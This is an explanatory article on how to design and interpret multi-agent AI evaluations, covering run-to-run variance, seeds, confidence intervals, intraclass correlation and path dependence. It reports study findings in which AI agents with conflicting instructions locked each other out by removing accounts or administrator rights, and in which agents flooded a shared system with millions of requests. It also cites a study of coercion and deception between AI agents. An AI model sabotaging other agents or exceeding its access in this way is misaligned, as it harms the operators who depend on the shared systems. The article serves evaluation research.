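# Statistical design and cost of multi-agent AI evaluations

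## What a multi-agent evaluation is and what one run tells

A multi-agent evaluation tests several AI agents in a shared environment and measures what they do together. Each agent is a language model connected to a program that describes the model's surroundings to it, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Researchers have measured how much work groups of agents got done when writing software in a common codebase, how high prices went when they priced goods in a simulated market, and how long a limited resource lasted when they shared it.

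Testing the agents one at a time would be cheaper, but the results can be badly misleading about how the group performs. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents held favoured the worse option. Individual agents held the decisive facts for the better one, and had to bring them up and be believed. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

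### An invented job queue, and the terms it illustrates

This example, including every number, is invented. Five agents share a job queue for 50 rounds. Each agent has its own jobs to finish and may send the queue any number of requests per round. The queue can finish at most ten jobs a round, or 500 in all, and must process every request, including repeats, before it starts work on the jobs. If it finishes no jobs for five rounds in a row, it counts as collapsed and the test stops. Six models, A to F, are candidates to run the agents. The evaluator records whether the queue collapses and how many jobs finish.

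A *run* is one complete execution of the test; many papers call it an episode. The *configuration* is everything the evaluator fixes before a run: the models, their roles and prompts, and the environment settings, such as the limit of ten jobs a round. The configuration includes the *agent mix*, which is the set of models that fill the five positions and the number of copies of each. For example, replacing two of five copies of model A with copies of model B changes the mix. The *scenario* is the situation the agents are in, here a shared queue. The *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, such as the one that decides whose requests the queue reads first. When authors report "five seeds", they usually mean five repeated runs of one configuration.

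In a more extreme real case, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that queried the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The distinction between a run and a configuration affects how observations are counted. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, had each model coordinate or manage another agent through ten office tasks, such as tidying a data file. Each task was run three times, in conversations of at most 12 turns, which makes 30 runs per model and set-up. Because the experimenters fixed the task beforehand, these are ten configurations with three runs each under the definitions above. All 30 runs can be used to estimate a model's average over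 office tasks, but there are only three runs per task for estimating how much results on the same task vary.

### Few long runs in place of many short tasks

An ordinary benchmark for a single model is a long list of short tasks. If the list has 500 questions, one run yields 500 observations, because each answer is scored separately and does not affect the others.

A multi-agent test yields far fewer results than a question-and-answer benchmark. In the queue example, five agents make several hundred decisions over 50 rounds, but the run shows only whether collapse occurred and how many jobs were finished. Because a long run costs far more than a single question, evaluators repeat it sparingly, even when they are testing one agent alone. Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates a model running a vending-machine business over a long period. In a widely read ranking from the test,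 Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. Futurism reported that the Opus figure is an average over five runs.

The outcome of a multi-agent run also depends on how the agents interact. Suppose one agent in the queue sends a thousand requests in round 12 because another sent a hundred in round 11, and the queue collapses in round 20. Neither agent caused the collapse alone, and replacing either with a different model might have prevented it. Unlike a benchmark score, which describes one model, a collapse rate describes a model running with particular other models under particular settings, and it can change when those other models change.

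### What agents can do and what they tend to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and competitiveness. Cooperativeness and competitiveness have separate scales because an agent can be high on both, like a player in a team game.

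The two kinds of measure behave differently, and the difference has a precise form. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that predicts whether a given test taker will pass a given item, commonly models capability as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities that assumption fails, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves:

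P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band where it helps the task. A and a are scaled so that the probability reaches 1 in the middle of the band and falls to about one half at its ends. In the job queue, the tendency might be persistence. An agent that never resends a lost request leaves work undone, and one that resends it every second helps overload the queue.

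Using this model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted task success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They tested four propensities in models answering questions by themselves, so their results support the distinction between capabilities and propensities but do not show that it carries over to groups. The scales are also still coarse. For their larger battery, Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items with a target band on a seven-level scale, and had a second model judge the band without seeing the target. The target and judged bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

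Multi-agent tests measure both capability and propensity, and reports do not always make clear which. Anthropic, for example, lists multi-agent tasks among the capability evaluations of its model Claude Opus 4.8, but its account of its group experiments attributes much of the trouble to propensity. Every model tested understood in the abstract that a source may have its own interests and that agreement proves little, but Anthropic found that the models lacked a disposition to act on this unprompted.

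The distinction affects how many runs are needed. If one agent locks another out of a computer in a single run, that is enough to show that it can, although an agent that fails once may succeed on the next try. A tendency is how often an agent does something, and nobody can estimate a frequency from one case.

### Ten runs in numbers

Suppose the evaluator runs the invented queue ten times with five copies of model A, and the runs finish 410, 380, 430, 120, 400, 420, 390, 150, 440 and 360 jobs. The queue collapses in the two runs that finish 120 and 150.

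The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of runs, 3,500 / 10 = 350. The *standard deviation* describes how far single runs typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we square each run's distance from 350, add the squares (121,000), divide by one less than the number of runs (9) and take the square root, which gives about 116.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from having only a sample. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 116 / √10, or about 37 jobs. More runs shrink the standard error, though slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. The standard deviation stays near 116 however many runs there are, because it measures how much the queue varies from run to run. By comparison, if a model answers 70% of 500 independent benchmark questions correctly,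 the standard error is about two percentage points. The standard error here is larger relative to the estimate, at about a tenth of the mean.

A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range around the mean. With ten runs, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side of the mean (1.96 with many runs), which here gives 267 to 433 jobs. If many evaluators each did ten runs and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. The calculation assumes that the means of such ten-run sets follow roughly a bell curve, and two collapses in ten runs make that assumption somewhat doubtful.

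*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose model B truly finishes 100 fewer jobs than model A on average, with the same spread, and the evaluator gives each model ten runs. The standard error of the difference is then 116 × √(2/10), or about 52 jobs. A conventional test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, would detect the gap in about 45% of such studies. In the other 55% or so, the evaluator would report no significant difference, even though model B does over a quarter less work than model A.

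### Anthropic's conflict experiment

The experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 had far more runs than that. Each run had three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to port the same Python backend on a fourth machine to another programming language. Each had a different target language, so their instructions were incompatible, and at the start none had any indication that the others existed. The experimenters observed them for four hours.

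They did this 120 times with each of six models (Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and Mythos Preview and 5), according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*, which relays a Business Insider report. In the terms used above, that is one scenario, six agent mixes (each with three copies of one model), and 720 runs totaling up to 2,880 hours.

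Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds of ending:

- Force: one agent locks the others out, for example by removing their accounts or their administrator rights.
- Passivity: all agents but one refuse to go on.
- Truce: all agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict is still open when the time is up.

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Slashdot, again citing Business Insider, puts the share that ended by force at about 60%. These figures measure propensity only in this scenario, with identical models. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave in more varied ways because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claudes.

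A single run of Opus 4.6 in which one agent locks out the other two shows that the model can do this. It doesn't settle how much the transcript should change one's view of the risk in real use. Anthropic says in a separate post on its alignment research blog that this depends on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in deployment and whether the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. More runs of the same test can show how typical the transcript is, but they would settle neither of those questions.

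A single run gives a very poor estimate of how often agents make peace. A reader who saw one Mythos 5 run would almost certainly have seen a truce and correctly concluded that these agents tend to make peace, but one run is not enough evidence for that conclusion. One truce in one run is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true truce rate anywhere between 2.5% and 100%, because even a model that makes peace in one run out of forty will sometimes do so in the run observed. Narrowing that range to a few percentage points takes something like Anthropic's 120 runs.

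A single run is also an unreliable guide to the more combative models. If 60% of a model's runs end by force, four in ten readers who each read one run would see no lockout. Two people who read different runs of that model would disagree about whether it ends conflicts by force with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, even though both runs started from the same instructions and both people described what they saw accurately.

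## Why identical set-ups give different results

Two runs with the same instructions can end differently because the configuration leaves many small events undecided. The table gives an example of each kind of event from the invented job queue and shows whether reusing the seed reproduces it.

| Source of variation | Example in the job queue | Does a fixed seed reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | An agent writes "resend" where it wrote "wait" in another run | Yes, if the evaluator hosts the model and seeds its sampler; not reliably through a company's API |
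| Non-deterministic inference | Rounding on the server tips a near-tie between "resend" and "wait" | No |
| Environment randomness | The queue draws at random whose requests it reads first | Yes |
| Order in which agents act | Two agents send requests at almost the same moment | Yes, if a program assigns the turns; no, if agents act in real time |
| Tool and network failures | A reply arrives too late, so the agent sends its request again | No, unless the evaluator simulates the failures |
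| Noise in the grader | A model that marks cooperation gives one transcript 60 points, then 70 | Only if the grader is seeded and runs deterministically; a program that counts finished jobs has no such noise |

### What a seed leaves open

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each position it computes a score z for every token it knows, and a sampler then draws token i with probability

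P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the *temperature*. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. As T approaches 0, the token with the highest score takes all the probability, so temperature 0 in principle removes the draw.

Sampling alone can produce what looks like a finding. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a chain of agents that looks for rare diseases matching a patient's case. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that work after the one that ranks the diseases, and reran the chain on 624 patients each time. These removals could not alter the ranking, but the share of patients whose disease came first still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because every rerun sampled the ranking agent again at temperature 0.3. Taken at face value, the largest change would mean that the agent that writes up the results was harming the diagnosis.

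Setting the temperature to 0 does not make runs repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists provider-side batching, load balancing and reduced numerical precision as causes of variation that remain at temperature 0 with a seeded sampler. Over three identical runs of a database benchmark, the standard deviation of the pass rate was 1.2 to 3.2 points, depending on the model. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studied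 groups of conversing models and found that, for two of the models tested, runs differed from each other more at temperature 0 than at some higher temperatures.

Evaluators who control the inference software can remove even this variation. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports exact replays of a five-agent committee that discussed a policy choice for 20 rounds. The experimenters needed exact replay to see the later effects of changing a single token, and they looked for sensitive positions where the chosen token had only a small lead over the runner-up. But an exact replay is a copy of an old run, so it adds nothing to an estimate of how often the committee reaches a given decision.

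Resetting the environment also removes only part of the variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, starts every run from the same state, yet scores on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across runs of the same model. Timing is harder to control. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, response times could affect which of the three agents changed the shared machine first. Slow responses can also count directly against the score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) set a limit of 120 seconds per query and counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers, because users would experience these as failures too. Under this rule, a busy server lowers the model's measured accuracy.

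An evaluator who reuses one seed for all repeated runs may therefore get neither identical runs nor a full measure of how much results vary. The runs still differ, because the seed does not control the provider's servers, but they all share the same random draws in the environment. In the job queue, the same agent might have its requests read first in the opening round of every run, and the spread between runs would leave out the effect of going first. Using a new seed for each run, and recording it, avoids this.

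### Splitting the variance into parts

The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation, and unlike standard deviations, variances of independent sources add up. The law of total variance makes this exact. For a score Y obtained in scenario S,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(Y | S)].

E[Y | S] is the average score that the agents would get over endless runs of scenario S. The first term is thus the variance between scenarios, and the second is the average variance within one scenario. Applying the law again inside each scenario, with R for the run, separates the run from the grader:

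Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(E[Y | S, R] | S)] + E[Var(Y | S, R)].

The last term is the variance that remains when the grader marks the same transcript repeatedly.

Suppose a model grades the cooperation of the queue agents from 0 to 100 in many scenarios. The standard deviation is 12 points between scenario averages, 9 between runs of the same scenario, and 8 between repeated gradings of the same run. The variances are 144, 81 and 64, which sum to 289, so single scores have a standard deviation of 17. Scenarios account for half of the variance, runs for 28% and the grader for 22%.

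More runs shrink only some of this. With n scenarios, T runs of each and one grading per run, the variance of the overall average is

144 / n + (81 + 64) / (nT).

With five scenarios and one run of each, the standard error is 7.6 points. Ten runs of each reduce it to 5.6, but more runs can't reduce it below 5.4, because the five scenarios may be easier or harder than others the evaluator could have chosen. An evaluator who wants to know only about these five can leave out the first term, which measures the variation between scenarios.

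Finding out how much of the variation comes from the grader requires repeating both the whole test and the grading alone. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, ran the whole test three times with each of two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points in the success rate. It also had the grading model judge a fixed set of transcripts three times for each model, which gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. The paper concludes that both kinds of noise are small because the ranking of the models never changed. However, the grader's noise is about as large as the noise of a complete rerun. For the second model it is larger, which would be impossible if both numbers were exact and each rerun also went through the grader. Three repeats give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. Assuming a bell curve, the 95% interval runs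 from about half the measured value to six times it.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, condenses the split into one number. It is the share of total variance that lies between groups of observations rather than within them:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

Here, a group is all the runs of one scenario or task. The ICC also equals the correlation between the scores of two runs of the same scenario. In the example it is 144 / 289, or 0.50, and with a perfectly consistent grader it would be 144 / 225, or 0.64. When outcomes are either success or failure, an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a success rate of 50% and an ICC of 1. An agent that solves every task half of the time has the same success rate but an ICC of 0.

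### Repeated runs of single agents

The best measurements of run-to-run variation come from four studies of single agents working alone. Applying their results to groups of agents would require further evidence.

The largest study of this variation is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that an agent has to repair. Each model ran in two *scaffolds* (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures. Each of these twelve configurations attempted the whole set ten times, making 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and rest on one run each, so some of them may be noise.

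Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the spread in these tests, and in some configurations increased it. It could also change the score. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may measure a noticeably worse agent.

Results on single tasks vary much more between runs than the total score, which may differ by only a few points. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. Each score is an average over 500 tasks, so the within-task variance is about 500 × 0.014² = 0.098 if results on different tasks vary independently. The total variance of a success-or-failure outcome at this success rate is 0.239 × 0.761 = 0.182. More than half of the total variance therefore comes from differences between runs of the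 same task, which gives an ICC of roughly 0.46. This estimate is imprecise because the standard deviation comes from ten runs. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents that use websites, where two runs can have nearly the same success rate but disagree on many individual tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two attempts first differ. For DeepSWE-preview, the first differing token typically came at position 5 at temperature 1.0 and at position 56 at temperature 0, both very early in a long transcript. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first attempt then looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Small early differences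 can determine how a run ends, but this is only one example, and most early differences in wording probably don't affect the result.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC instead of the spread of whole scores. They gave several models 64 attempts at each question from GAIA, which tests general assistants, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The researchers follow a convention from medical research in which values below 0.50 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

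On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 reached 44.2% and 0.629. These figures imply that the variance within a question rose from about 0.04 to 0.09, so they don't support Mustahsan and colleagues' conclusion that consistency improved along with accuracy. GPT-4o failed nearly every time, which left little total variance. Its within-question variance was therefore small, even though it was a large share of that total. The ICC is useful for planning, but the within-question variance should be reported with it.

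Their estimates are also too high when there are few attempts per question. They calculate the variance between questions from each question's average score, and an average over T attempts still contains σ²_within / T of run noise. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. Subtracting this noise would correct most of the error.

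The third study, *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), is more recent and uses stronger models. Its agents investigate simulated physical, biological and other systems. An agent spends a limited budget on experiments, proposes a program that describes the system, and passes if the program predicts the results of unseen experiments. Nine agents each investigated 80 systems from 20 domains once. For a single agent, 53% of the variance in outcomes came from some domains and systems being harder than others, and 6% from agents being better in some domains than others. The remaining 41% was specific to one agent on one system, and because each agent investigated each system only once, it is unclear whether those results reflect lasting strengths or luck.

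To find out, Ji and colleagues ran four of the agents twice more.

| Agent | Systems | Solved in each of three runs | Same outcome all three times | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 20 | 11, 13, 13 | 12 | 0.45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 9, 8, 12 | 13 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 18, 18, 16 | 66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 17, 16, 15 | 68 | 0.69 |

For DeepSeek and Gemini, variation between runs accounted for 63% of the variation specific to each combination of agent and system. For GPT and Claude, variation between runs was larger than the total for such combinations estimated across the nine agents. The weaker agents, DeepSeek and Gemini, look steadier mainly because they fail most systems every time. GPT and Claude solve about half, and a success-or-failure outcome varies most when the chance of success is near half. The repeats were not perfectly identical,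 because each used new random noise in the simulated measurements, and Ji and colleagues moved 34 of the 80 additional GPT and Claude runs to a different provider route when the accounts ran out of credit.

The last of the four results concerns the statistical model that people use for repeated scores. If an agent solves a task with probability p and makes k independent attempts, the number of successes follows a *binomial* distribution, whose variance is kp(1 − p). Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially with agents, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. They used a *beta-binomial* model instead, in which the probability of success is itself a random draw for each batch of attempts. The variance is then

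kp(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1) / (κ + 1)],

where a smaller κ means that attempts in a batch resemble each other more. With ten attempts and p = 0.5, the binomial variance is 2.5. With κ = 4 it is 7, and the standard deviation grows from 1.6 to 2.6 successes.

Buran and Čadek tried this model on two benchmarks, the mathematics problems of AIME 2025 and the tool-use tasks of Toolathlon, and it fitted much better on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find known security flaws in software, also reports that the beta-binomial version fits far better.

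The excess has two possible explanations. Attempts made together may share some circumstance, such as the state of a provider's servers that day. Or the models may predict p badly, because both studies calculate an agent's chance of success on a task from the agent's overall ability and the task's difficulty, and an agent can be unusually good at one task. A better fit does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an interval that assumes independent attempts with the predicted probability will be too narrow.

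### Whether interaction adds variance

Multi-agent runs have more sources of randomness than single-agent runs, and what one agent writes becomes input for the others, but multi-agent results do not necessarily vary more.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of models that discuss a question before they vote or merge their views. Across 12 policy scenarios, tiny changes at the start could lead to different conversations and different final decisions. Committees run through commercial APIs also differed between identical runs at temperature 0. The size of the effect depended on the models' roles, which models were on the committee and how much of the earlier discussion they were given.

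*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better in any single round by defecting. The experimenters changed only how the prompt presented the same information, for example by describing the agent's character in plain sentences, a bulleted list or a table, and measured how far the cooperation rate moved. In one condition, the opponent followed a fixed rule, such as always cooperating or copying the agent's last move, and the experimenters averaged the size of the shift over four such rules. In the other, two copies of the model played each other. Each condition had 30 runs.

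Switching from plain sentences to a bulleted list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against fixed opponents. When two copies of the model played each other, the same switch lowered cooperation by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Interaction between copies also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2, from 10 points to 1.

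Switching from plain sentences to a table gave the opposite result for GPT-5.2. Its cooperation rate changed by 59 percentage points against fixed opponents but by only 1 point between two copies of the model, which cooperated in about 98% of rounds with one format and 97% with the other.

The 12 changes of format, wording or memory, each tested on four models, give 48 comparisons. Interaction amplified the shift in 9, damped it in 15, and made no detectable difference in the other 24. Ye and colleagues did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons, so two or three of the 24 differences they did detect could be false alarms. The design may also account for part of the amplification, because the new format applied to only one player against a fixed opponent but to both players when two copies played each other.

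These are shifts in an average after a deliberate change, so they don't measure how much identical runs vary. The two are related, though, because a randomly chosen token is also a small change that the other agent may amplify or damp. Ye and colleagues' results do give an indirect hint about variance. The 95% interval around GPT-5.2's 75-point shift runs from 62 to 88 points, which, with 30 pairs of runs, implies a standard deviation of about 35 points in the difference between paired runs. Nearly all the plain-sentence runs must have been close to full cooperation, so most of this spread has to come from the runs with the bulleted list, even though both formats used the same two copies of the model.

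The job queue can either reduce variation or amplify it. If one agent slows down while the others have work waiting, the queue uses the spare capacity for their jobs and still finishes about ten a round, so the total varies less than the output of any single agent. If an overload delays replies and the agents resend their requests, the extra requests delay replies further, and a small difference in timing can decide whether the queue collapses.

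Designs that average or vote can reduce variance by simple arithmetic. If n agents each give an estimate with variance σ², and any two estimates have correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

If one agent's answer has variance σ², the average of five independent agents' answers has a variance of 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.6 between agents, the variance of the average is 0.68σ². Majority voting can also reduce variance. If five agents each answer correctly with probability 0.7, independently of each other, the majority is right 84% of the time, and the variance of the outcome falls from 0.21 for a single agent to 0.14 for the majority. Lower variance doesn't always mean a better result. If each agent is right with probability 0.3, the variance falls by the same amount, but the majority is wrong 84% of the time.

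The arithmetic holds only if the agents answer separately. In Shimao and colleagues' committees, the members discussed the question before deciding, so an odd remark early on could sway several votes at once. Whether five agents vote before or after they talk may greatly change how much their decisions vary from run to run, even with the same models, prompts and voting rule.

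## When early events settle the outcome of a run

*Path dependence* means that early chance events in a process strongly determine its outcome. For example, when a committee talks before it votes, an odd remark matters more at the start of the discussion than at the end. Two runs of the same configuration can both look stable halfway through and still end differently.

The law of total variance gives a way to measure this. Let Y be the outcome of a run and H_t everything that has happened in it up to time t. Then

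S(t) = Var(E[Y | H_t]) / Var(Y)

is the share of the final variance that the first t steps have already settled. It is 0 at the start, when all runs are still the same, and 1 at the end. If a run has T steps that each add an independent amount with the same variance to the outcome, S(t) equals t/T. In a path-dependent run, S(t) is far above t/T early on.

Path dependence is different from high variance, sensitivity to starting conditions, and drift. Outcomes can vary widely between runs without depending much on early events. Suppose the server behind the invented job queue had a 1% chance of breaking down for good in each of the 50 rounds. About 40% of runs would end in a breakdown, but the first ten rounds would settle only 16% of the variance in whether a run breaks down, slightly less than their 20% share of the rounds. Sensitivity to starting conditions concerns differences that exist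 before the first round. For example, GPT-5.2's low cooperation in Ye and colleagues' bulleted-list runs came from a prompt format that all those runs shared. Drift is a change over time that is common to all runs. If the queue agents send more requests in later rounds, those rounds differ from early ones, but every run may still end the same way.

### The Pólya urn

The standard mathematical example starts with an urn that holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. A colour that comes up early is therefore more likely to come up again.

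After t draws the urn holds t + 2 balls. The probability of any particular sequence of k red and t − k blue draws is a product of fractions, one per draw. The numerators are 1, 2, ..., k for the red draws and 1, 2, ..., t − k for the blue ones, and the denominators run from 2 to t + 1. The product is k!(t − k)!/(t + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours. There are t!/(k!(t − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k red draws is 1/(t + 1), which is the same for every k from 0 to t.

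A number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to t has variance t(t + 2)/12. The share of red balls is (k + 1)/(t + 2), so its variance is

[t(t + 2)/12] / (t + 2)² = t / (12(t + 2)),

which approaches 1/12 as the draws go on. The chance of adding a red ball always equals the current share of red, so the best forecast of the final share is the current share. The part of the final variance already settled is therefore the variance of the current share divided by 1/12:

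S(t) = t / (t + 2).

The table compares this with 1,000 independent coin flips, where the outcome is the final share of heads.

| Draws or flips so far | Settled in the urn | Settled in the coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 83% | 1% |
| 100 | 98% | 10% |

Before the first draw, every final share of red between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority in three urns out of four. If eight of the first ten are red, the share of red in the urn is 9/12, or 0.75, and the final share will typically be within about 0.12 of that.

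Path dependence is weaker when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with N balls, half of each colour, S(t) becomes t/(t + N), so with ten balls of each colour the first ten draws settle only a third of the variance. Agents with firm views resemble an urn that starts with many balls. Path dependence also varies with the strength of the feedback. If the chance of drawing a colour were proportional to the square of its number of balls, one colour would eventually be drawn every time. If it were proportional to the square root, the share would return to one half in the long run, however lopsided the first draws.

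### Runs that end in one of two states

Strong feedback tends to produce a few distinct kinds of outcome, so the mean can describe a result that hardly ever occurs. The ten runs of the invented queue averaged 350 finished jobs, but the eight that survived averaged 404, with a standard deviation of 27, and the two that collapsed averaged 135. The gap between these groups accounts for about 96% of the variance. The overall standard deviation of 116 therefore mostly reflects how often the queue collapses and is a poor measure of how much ordinary runs vary.

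Two different improvements can also raise the mean by the same amount. Halving the collapse rate from 20% to 10% would raise the mean to 377 jobs. Raising the output of surviving runs from 404 to 438 jobs, with the collapse rate unchanged, would have the same effect. An operator who depends on the queue would probably value the lower collapse rate much more.

For such outcomes, the evaluator should report how many runs ended in each state, with an interval, and the average within each state. For the queue, that is two collapses in ten runs (a 95% interval of 3% to 56%) and an average of 404 jobs in the other eight. With so few runs, the evaluator can easily list every result as well. The evaluator should write down a definition of each state, such as the queue's rule for collapse, before seeing the results. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, an average "level of conflict" would have merged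 lockouts and truces into a moderate disagreement that perhaps no run contained.

However, two clusters of endings do not prove path dependence, because the server that breaks down at random also produces them. Path dependence can also occur without clusters, as in the basic urn, whose final shares spread evenly from 0 to 1.

### The Music Lab and its language-model version

An experimenter can look for path dependence by letting the same situation develop several times in separate "worlds". Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with people in the Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Participants chose which of 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, and could download the ones they heard. In each of two experiments, participants in eight worlds saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded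 each song, while those in a ninth world saw no counts. In the worlds with counts, success was more unequal among songs, and the successful songs differed more from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the page listed the songs in order of popularity.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw 48 titles of newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any number of them. Every model populated 17 worlds:

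- One independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts.
- Eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the current number of recommendations beside each title, in random order.
- Eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the same counts with the most recommended songs at the top.

The agents acted one after another and never exchanged messages. Information passed from one agent to the next only through the counts and, in the strong condition, the order of the titles.

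The researchers used the 2006 experiment's measure of *unpredictability*. If p_j(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in world j, the song's unpredictability is the average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over the 28 pairs of the eight worlds, and U is the average of this over the 48 songs. U is small because the average song has a share of only 2%. Multiplying it by 24 gives the average fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make one world's shares match another's.

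Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239 over the 13 models, so two worlds of the same model typically differed in 57% of their recommendations. For two random halves of the independent world, also with 720 agents each, U was 0.0028, a difference of about 7% of recommendations. Agents who judged the songs separately reached nearly the same overall result each time, while agents who saw the counts often made different songs popular.

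Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce U under strong influence for the eight models that answer without first reasoning at length. U was 0.0292 at 1.0 and 0.0306 at 0.7. Letting agents in all 13 populations read 12 songs instead of four reduced U only from 0.0239 to 0.0201.

To see whether early choices were responsible, Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's success in a given world: its share among that world's first 30 agents, and its share in the independent world, which they treat as its intrinsic appeal. The table gives the correlations for people, the averages of the two model classes, and two individual models.

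| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Eight non-reasoning models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

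In most of these populations, the early choices predicted a song's success better than its appeal did, and worlds with the same songs still ended differently. A high correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and the final ranking would not by itself show that early choices settled the outcome, because a song that everyone likes does well both early and late. Gemma 3 4B is the most extreme case, since its first 30 agents fixed the ranking almost completely, and that ranking had little to do with what the same model preferred without the counts.

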